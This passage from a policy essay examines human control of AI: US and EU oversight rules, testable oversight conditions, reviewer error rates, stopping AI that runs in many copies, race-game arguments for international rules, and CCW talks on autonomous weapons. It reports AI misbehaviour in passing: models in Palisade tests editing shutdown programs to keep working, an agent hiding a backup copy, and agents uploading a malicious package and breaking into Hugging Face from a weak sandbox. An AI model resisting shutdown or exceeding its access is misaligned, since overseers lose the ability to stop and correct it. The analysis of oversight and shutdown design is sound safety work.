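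In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires all AI in national security to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor how a system operates and take corrective action as needed. Under this definition, a person supervises the system but need not approve each action. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require continuous and rigorous human oversight. It would also make it US policy to use autonomy and AI in defence as much as practicable.

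The European Union's AI Act does not cover military systems, but it describes the overseer's job in more detail. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

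- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate, even though these authorities' mistakes can lead to detention or deportation.

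Article 14 does not set a minimum time for each decision or say how many errors an overseer must catch. It also treats automation bias mainly as something to be aware of. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on the suppliers of AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect this awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual warns about automation bias much more easily than whether an official, tired from handling many cases, kept the warning in mind.

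### Six conditions that one can test

None of these texts contains a pass mark, and diplomats negotiating a text on weapons face the same difficulty. But most of what the texts ask for can be broken down into six conditions, each of which an inspector could check:

1. **Information.** The overseer can see what the system is doing and why, preferably with some evidence that does not come from the system itself.
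2. **Understanding.** She can say in which situations the system is likely to be wrong. An inspector can show her unfamiliar cases and ask her to predict what it will do.
3. **Time.** The time between the first warning and the harm is longer than she needs to notice, decide and act. Drills can measure this.
4. **Authority.** She may stop the system without asking anyone and without damaging her career. If nobody has ever used this power, it may exist only on paper.
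5. **Interruption.** The stop works on the whole system, including when the network is down or the system is malfunctioning. The only convincing test is to use it.
6. **Accountability.** Somebody was responsible before the failure, and the records are good enough to reconstruct what happened.

Control can fail when a single condition is missing. Knight Capital's staff could interrupt the system but did not understand what was wrong. The OpenAI staff on call on 27 June saw the alarm but misjudged how serious it was. When jamming cuts the link to a drone, the operator loses both information and the ability to interrupt it, so any control she has must come from decisions she made before launch.

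### Two errors in 2,000 decisions

Time is the easiest condition to quantify. Suppose an official has to approve 2,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour shift. She has 14.4 seconds for each decision if she never takes a break. If the system makes one error per 1,000 decisions, she has to find two errors among the 2,000.

If the official approved everything without reading it, 99.9 per cent of her decisions would be correct. Her record would look almost the same as a conscientious colleague's, and her manager would probably notice only that she was faster. She would also see, hour after hour, that the system is right, so becoming less attentive would be a reasonable response.

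Managers can measure how attentive reviewers are by planting errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a reviewer finds only 5 of 20 planted errors, she catches about a quarter of errors, and if a shift contains two real ones, her chance of finding both is about 6 per cent. The test works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, and it cannot cover kinds of error that nobody has anticipated.

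Reviewing only the doubtful cases gives the official more time for each, but it can miss the errors of a biased system, which may be wrong with high confidence. If the system passes on the 100 decisions in which it has the least confidence, she has 288 seconds for each, which is enough to read a short file. But if its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, each of the two errors has only a 5 per cent chance of being among the 100, and in nine shifts out of ten she will see neither. Reviewing a random sample as well would at least show over time how often the system is wrong with high confidence.

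A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each misses one error in five, both will miss one in 25. A second reviewer who can see that the first has approved the case may look less carefully, and the share of errors both miss could then be much closer to one in five. So it matters that Article 14 requires the two people who check a face match to do so separately.

### How well people do it

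In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, the plane's identification signal did not register, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet, killing the pilot. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

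The men who fired at the Tornado had the authority and the technical ability to hold fire, but they lacked time, information from another source and a good understanding of when the software was likely to be wrong. Their decision would still have satisfied a rule that merely required a human to approve each shot.

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example on the other side. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

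Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a second source of information, knew the system's weaknesses and had some minutes to think. He was also lucky, and later said he had been far from certain that the warning was false. The case shows that a person can correct a machine under extreme pressure, but not how often people would. Another officer might have passed the warning on, although his superiors could then have questioned it too.

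Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for such over-reliance by asking people in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human, and letting them change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust the advice slightly. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore make some operators more likely to over-rely on AI. But the participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to trained soldiers.

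Ben Green, who studies technology ethics and policy at the University of Michigan, examined policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and by shifting blame to the people at the end of the process. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that Article 14 relies on oversight without any evidence that it works. That complaint is slightly overstated, because in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, a human maintainer refused to approve an agent's malicious code even though several fake identities pressed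 him to. But one success doesn't show how often oversight works, and the burden of proof that Green proposes seems right.

Less is known about how well people supervise AI agents. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that experienced users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They had apparently moved from approving each action to supervising the agent as it worked. This may be a sensible use of their attention, since few people can read hundreds of permission requests a day carefully. However, the data don't measure how many mistakes users miss. Users also have to be watching an agent to interrupt it, which is unlikely if it works through the night or if they run ten at once.

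### Stopping a system that runs in many copies

An emergency stop for an AI model has to reach every copy, and a model can run in thousands of copies on computers in several countries. Suppose that each copy has a 99.9 per cent chance of receiving and obeying the order to stop, and that failures are independent. With 1,200 copies, roughly the number of agents on the message board in the Hugging Face attack, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one keeps running.

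Engineers also need to know what counts as a copy. OpenAI missed one version of its research model in the first shutdown and found it running days later. A company cannot shut down stolen copies or copies it has published for anyone to download.

Stopping the model may also leave its work running. Switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from other people's computers, and stopping an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests would not have deleted the accounts and instructions it left behind. An effective emergency stop therefore has to cancel passwords and access keys, delete scheduled tasks, and find any programs or other agents that the stopped agent started. This is possible only if someone has kept a record of these from the beginning.

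Engineers can also design a system to stop by default. For example, each copy could lose access to its tools unless it receives new permission every ten minutes. Nobody would then have to reach every copy to shut them all down, because any copy that received no permission would stop. The US directive applies a similar idea to weapons by requiring them to end an attack that they cannot complete within the intended time and area. But a network failure, or an enemy who blocks the signal, would also stop every copy. That could be dangerous in a hospital or a power grid, which is why the EU requires systems to halt "in a safe state".

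Human control also requires that someone be able to shut the system down. The White House memorandum says that no company may be able to disable an AI system on which US forces depend. The government has an obvious reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a battle. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw could then shut down only its civilian customers' copies, and would have to ask the Pentagon to shut down the military's.

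Human control also depends on whether the model will let itself be stopped. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Most models let this happen, but a few sometimes altered the shutdown program so that they could continue, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, and the models they tested complied when told that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Palisade still found some resistance with clear instructions.

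These models were probably trying to finish their task rather than to survive, much like the agent in the earlier example that hid a backup copy to keep a website online. For an engineer, the motive matters less than whether different wording could change the result, and it could. An emergency stop should therefore work without the model's cooperation, by cutting off power, computing resources or network access from outside. The model should also be unable to change the stop mechanism. In Palisade's experiment, the models could edit the program that was meant to stop them. Proposals for agreements on advanced AI include duties to maintain such a shutdown capability, but these duties would achieve little if asking the model to stop were enough to meet them.

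### Delay and human error

Critics say human approval slows systems down and adds human mistakes without making anyone safer. The claim about delay is plainly true in some cases. If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has 83 seconds. An officer might assess one missile in that time, but not twenty. Approval can also take too long well before a battle. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in September 2026 to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. His memo is about how long officials take to clear the equipment for use, not about approving single shots, but people can die from either kind of delay if nobody is allowed to shoot down a drone.

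The claim about mistakes is also stronger than supporters of human control tend to admit, because the more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a human to improve on it. Suppose the official with 2,000 decisions catches nine in ten of the system's errors but wrongly overturns 1 per cent of its correct decisions. If the system makes two errors, she removes 1.8 of them on average and adds about 20, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 2 to about 20. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, she removes 90 of its 100 errors and adds 19, so the number falls from 100 to 29.

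This calculation counts every error equally, which is rarely right. If the official wrongly stops a payment, someone may wait a day for a second opinion, but people die if she wrongly approves an attack. When a wrong approval does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the 1.8 errors she removes would have done nine times as much harm as the 20 she adds. Where a refusal is also dangerous, as in missile defence, the errors she adds can do more harm than those she removes. Human approval therefore makes most sense for serious, irreversible actions that can wait.

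People can also change the reviewer's task instead of asking the reviewer to try harder. The simplest way is to reserve approval for what matters. A Pentagon policy that took effect in September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to the parts of a program that security or safety depends on, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Other AI-generated code still goes through review and security testing, but under the rule people at least know where their approval matters most.

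An organisation can also slow the system to a pace its reviewers can match. At 200 decisions a shift, the official would have 144 seconds for each. The organisation would then need ten officials to do the same work, which removes much of the saving from automation. If it is unwilling to pay for them, it should not claim that a human checks every decision.

When people cannot keep up with a system, they can limit what it is able to do. Navies justify anti-missile guns on ships this way. Article 36 notes that the case for their lawful use depends on operators understanding what the sensors react to and controlling where and for how long the gun is active. The crew cannot judge each missile, but it can keep the gun off unless an attack is likely and no airliner is near. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a sandbox without internet access, a spending limit, or a rule that it may draft emails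 but not send them. Such limits work only if somebody checks them. Anthropic, for example, wrongly believed that its agents had no internet access.

Designers also decide whether a system acts or holds back when its operator does not respond within a set time, such as ten seconds. Acting may be right when the target is an incoming missile. But when the target is a person, a system that acts without a response no longer requires the operator's approval. It only gives the operator a chance to object, which a busy operator will often miss.

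Human control can put armies and companies at a disadvantage. An army that slows its weapons to a speed its officers can follow may face an enemy that does not, and a company that employs ten reviewers competes with companies that employ one. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking over it. Until now, appointing an overseer has been much easier than giving that person the time, information and power to do the job.

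## Whether the rules must be international

Premise 4 is that national rules and existing law are not enough. For weapons, the dispute is mainly over whether the existing law of war is enough. Very little international law deals specifically with general-purpose AI, so the alternatives to a new agreement are national laws, pressure from customers and investors, and the companies' own promises.

### Why one country's rules might not be enough

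The simplest argument for international rules is that harm crosses borders. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, where programmers in any country could download it. Another country, however strict its AI law, would have had no say over that test. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

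Developers can also avoid national rules by renting data centres abroad, which is much easier than moving a few thousand researchers. Chinese companies already do this to get around US limits on chip sales. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. A company could avoid a safety law the same way. Governments can try to prevent this. In November 2026 Trump said he would not allow US companies to build data centres abroad, though for reasons unrelated to safety, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

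Governments also fear that restraint would leave them behind. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. A government that thinks like this will see a limit on its own companies as helping its rival, even if it would accept the same limit on both countries' companies.

### The race as a game

Game theory can make this fear more precise. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain the development of advanced AI or to race. Each outcome has two numbers, its value to A followed by its value to B, and higher is better.

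| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not solve the problem, because each state gains by breaking its promise.

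An agreement with penalties might. Let p be the chance that someone detects a state that races, and F the size of the penalty in the same units. Racing while the other state restrains is then worth 4 − pF on average, which is less than 3 only if

p × F > 1

The condition is the same if the other state races, because 2 − pF must then be less than 1.

To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed 2 points if inspectors would catch half of all violations, and 10 points if they would catch only one in ten, although the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the table is only 3. No court can impose such a penalty on a nuclear power. The most believable penalty is that the other state starts racing too. If the numbers stand for yearly benefits, the cheat then loses one point a year for as long as the race lasts, or 10 points over ten years. Any chance of detection above one in ten would then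 be enough to deter a patient government from a year of cheating. But the prospect of a ten-year race would do little to deter a government that expects a one-year head start to settle the contest for good.

The table also assumes that a state racing alone can control what it builds, but if premises 1 and 2 are right, it may not be able to. Suppose the danger to the racer cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and the other values stay the same. A state that expects its rival to show restraint will now do so too, even without the threat of a penalty, because 3 is more than 2.5. A state that expects its rival to race will still race, because 2 is more than 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each state mainly needs to be sure that the other will show restraint.

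If q is the probability that the other state shows restraint, then restraint is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, and racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 0.5q. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if q is more than two thirds. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will show restraint will race, even if both governments know that joint restraint would be best for them. Inspections would still be useful in this game, but more to reassure governments than to deter them.

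Restraint therefore depends heavily on whether rival governments believe that racing to build these systems would endanger their own countries. If only one believes it, the other will race anyway, and the first will race too because it expects the other to. Sharing evidence with each other about how dangerous the systems are could then do more to restrain rivals than a larger penalty would.

The numbers are invented, and real governments can choose among many degrees of restraint. Companies also race one another within a country. A US law could end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to obey it, but not the race between American and Chinese companies. Bengio objects to treating the race as a given. He told the Security Council that it "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against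 unilateral AI control*. He may be right about how the race began, but a company that wants to leave it still has to consider what the others will do.

### What national laws, markets and promises can do

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law on general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce its rules on them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

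The inequality from the race game also applies to companies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If it expected to gain €300 million by skipping a safety test, even that fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of detection was more than 50%.

In the United States, individual states have passed their own AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups.

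These laws are mild. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every half hour. California also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it fell under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer. The state laws also may not last, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

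California has an advantage over Brussels because most of the leading US developers have their headquarters in the state. Its law also covers catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally, while the EU's law applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. This difference matters because OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

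Some people expect the strictest market to set the standard for everyone. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Companies will obey a strict rule everywhere if the market is too large to give up and running two versions of a product costs more. This should work for some AI rules. Training a large model twice is very expensive, so a European rule on training would also shape the model that Americans use. But a company can easily switch off a feature in Europe or launch there later. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, complaining that the rules were unclear. A Chinese company with few European customers has even less reason to comply.

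Market pressure has a similar gap. Customers will leave a company whose product harms them, but they have less reason to leave one whose agents harm strangers, as happened in the July 2026 attacks. Even a company that would bear the loss itself, as Knight Capital did, may not check its systems well enough.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord could do some good, since outside auditors might well have noticed weak sandboxes at OpenAI. But it does not bind companies that did not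 sign, and it sets no penalty for signatories that break it.

Six days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Security Council that his company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. Such promises have some credibility, because OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training that summer. But their pauses lasted weeks, and nobody knows whether either company would hold back for a year while a competitor overtook it.

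A powerful state can also try to restrain its rivals without their consent. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The rules are mainly meant to preserve the US lead, but they could slow Chinese development more than any declaration has. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the restrictions also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, as Trump acknowledged, and once it can, the US will no longer be able to restrain it this way.

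National law can therefore do more than premise 4 may seem to suggest. For instance, a well-enforced American law could have required OpenAI and Anthropic to use better sandboxes. But a country cannot restrain its rivals through its own laws, and it may be unwilling to pass a strict law without some assurance that its rivals will also show restraint.

### Where governments and companies stand

The Trump administration objects mainly to international authority over AI. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" the technology. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was milder at the Security Council the next day. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions,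 and to cooperate by sharing best practices. In Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

Chinese officials support global governance. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Xi Jinping, visiting the White House the following day, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But China does not want AI development to slow down. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China called its talks with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China said that all countries have an equal right to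 develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. A treaty that capped the size of training runs might keep China in second place, so Beijing has a good reason to prefer rules on safety and access over rules that limit the pace of development.

The EU says its law is meant to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and European governments want rules that apply beyond their borders. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the Council meeting, called for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Guterres has long pushed for global governance of AI, but the UN has little power over it. The scientific panel that the General Assembly created in 2025 can assess evidence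 and warn governments, but it cannot inspect laboratories.

The heads of the companies asked the Council for more than the US government wants. Amodei called AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today". He proposed agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI was less specific about what rival countries should agree on, but said they had cooperated before when a powerful new technology appeared. He also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

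Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, focused instead on the case for open models, which anyone can download and run. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) quotes him as saying of the July attack that "we defended ourselves with AI". He expects attacks to come increasingly from proprietary systems, and defences to depend on open tools. All three executives have a commercial interest in their positions. OpenAI and Anthropic can meet expensive testing standards more easily than a small competitor can, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The executives may still be right, but their interests are a reason to have someone else write the standards.

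The speakers were closer on testing and incident reports than they sounded. Kratsios's exchange of best practices could lead to something like Amodei's common tests. They disagreed much more about whether anyone outside a country should be able to tell its companies that they have failed a test.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that Beijing confirmed the plan soon afterwards and that both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. The governments published few details. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the former US diplomat Jeannette Chu defends the talks as a way to see what China is doing and understand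 its vulnerabilities. That is a sound reason for Washington to talk, but it would not make Beijing more open.

The first dialogue took place in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. On 25 and 26 September both governments said in writing that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's one-page statement as light on details. The American fact sheet was not much clearer. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. It is unclear, for instance, whether Washington would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, in which one American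 company's agents broke into another American company.

The meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November is less well documented. The Chinese account includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. In it, Xi also says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the wording of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later, the United States had not published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

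American officials have described much more than this. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen he told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which no written statement mentions. On the same day, 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", saying of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." He didn't say what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. The day before, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported him rejecting global regulation. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects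 to rules made at the UN but not to a deal between two presidents.

Neither the channel nor the dialogue obliges anyone to hold back. In the race game, they don't change the payoffs but might change what each government expects of the other. A government that promptly reports an embarrassing incident gives its rival some reason to believe its next report. In a fast-moving crisis like those Payne simulated, a government could also use the channel to explain that an escalation was accidental, though this would help only if the other side believed the explanation.

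Mistrust has continued. The new American chip rules came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to them. But on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on some critical minerals, which kept the trade truce in place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

### The case against a global regulator

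Critics argue that an international body would be too slow. Many such bodies decide by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and have just given their experts two more years to work on the issue. If a rule for general-purpose AI took as long, the models it was written for would be long out of use by the time it was adopted.

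However, an agreement does not have to include every country at the start. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel only four months after agreeing to talk, though a channel is far easier to accept than a limit. Treaties can also allow quick updates. If members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, cannot reach consensus, they can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to update compute thresholds and lists of required tests. Countries would still have to agree on the original treaty, and those with the most advanced models would probably be the least willing to let others outvote them.

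Another objection is that a global regulator would concentrate power. If one body could decide who may build advanced AI, governments and companies would fight to control it, and governments that censor their own citizens would have a vote. Altman warned the Council that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else". This applies to an international agency as much as to a company. Licences could also shut out small developers and the open models that Delangue relies on.

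This objection is strong against a body that licenses every model, but much weaker against one that inspects and reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it does not decide who may build a reactor, and it must leave punishment to governments. An AI agency built this way would have little power to abuse, but it could also do little to enforce its rules, because the United States and China could each veto any penalty in the Security Council. As in the race game, the main penalty for either country would be that the other stops restraining itself. Even without an agency, a handful of companies and two governments already hold most of the power over AI.

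The hardest objection to answer is that only law-abiding states would obey international rules. The organisers of the Global Call cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, but that treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. If an AI treaty were no better at detecting violations, honest states would slow down while cheats caught up without their knowing.

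Supporters can reply that national rules have the same weakness in a worse form, because a country that restrains itself alone does not even have a promise of restraint from its rivals. An agreement can also penalise countries that stay outside it. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that have not joined, and the IDAIS scientists want to make access to global markets depend on an audit of each country's AI rules. Criminals and terrorists will not join a treaty, but they cannot easily build the data centres needed to train a leading model, and a treaty could oblige states to police any data centres on their territory. None of this stops a government that can cheat without anyone noticing, because no penalty would ever be applied.

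## Rules for autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. By 2026 many agreed on roughly what a treaty should contain, but they still disagree about whether to have one. There are no comparable talks on nuclear command, only a few short commitments that humans will stay in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

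### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

The best-known treaty proposal, from the ICRC, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons, subject to limits on the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC's joint appeal with the UN adds a requirement that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

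The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon, and a weapon launched in between may not detect the change.

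The ban on unpredictable weapons mainly protects against error. A commander who cannot say roughly what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether the attack will be lawful. But a weapon can be predictable and still biased, for example if it mistakes every white van for a military vehicle. The requirement that someone be able to explain the weapon helps more with bias, because an engineer who knows which features the weapon reacts to may notice the problem with white vans before anyone launches it.

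The ban on targeting people removes the descriptions most likely to be biased. If nobody has to describe a fighter by age, sex, clothing or phone card, software cannot apply that description to civilians. The State of Palestine warned the CCW's experts about gender bias in such systems in 2023, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). The ban would not help if software looking for tanks failed to detect some of the civilians next to them.

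Limits on place, time and scale reduce the harm from error and bias because they reduce the number of decisions a weapon makes. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 2 per cent in an area with 20 civilian vehicles and 86 per cent in an area with 2,000. A weapon biased against one model of van may attack every one it finds, but it will find fewer in a small area.

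Supervision works best against random errors that the operator can see in time. It does much less about a bias that the operator shares.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The CCW's members set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. From 2024 to 2026 the group held 30 days of formal meetings, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, on elements of a future instrument. Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but its members were still negotiating that evening. In den Bosch recommended that they "stop the clock", and they finished in the early hours of the next day.

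A few days later, In den Bosch presented the report to a meeting that prepared the Review Conference. According to the transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements include:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which says what the other elements apply to;
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
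- a requirement for control and human judgement, with details of how people should exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The word order in "control and human judgement" may matter. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. If "human" applies only to "judgement", a government could argue that software may exercise control as long as a person made a judgement beforehand. Türkiye came close to this reading before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. The delegate added that "must" in the text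 only reflects obligations a state already has.

States weakened the text during the last session. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes to widely supported provisions. States cut references to ethical considerations and to a weapon's design and development. They also removed the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, which the ICRC had called essential. In den Bosch described a requirement to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, which may partly overlap with the deleted requirements. But a commander can have a rough idea of what a weapon will do without being able to explain why, which makes her less likely to discover a bias.

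Removing design and development from the rules also matters for bias, because developers introduce much of it when they choose the data and train the system. An operator can limit where she uses a biased weapon, but she usually cannot find or repair the bias.

The drafts addressed bias directly, and Human Rights Watch wanted to keep their references to preventing and mitigating it. Mexico argued, according to a United Nations transcript, that possible algorithmic bias makes it necessary to test weapons in conditions as unpredictable as real combat. The campaign Stop Killer Robots doubted that realistic simulations would be enough, because they give only an indication of how simpler systems will behave. Human Rights Watch does not list bias among the deletions, so the references may have survived, though In den Bosch did not mention bias when he summarised the report. Even if they did, a duty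 to mitigate bias is hard to enforce unless someone specifies how much bias is too much and for which groups developers have to measure it.

### Three systems under the proposed rules

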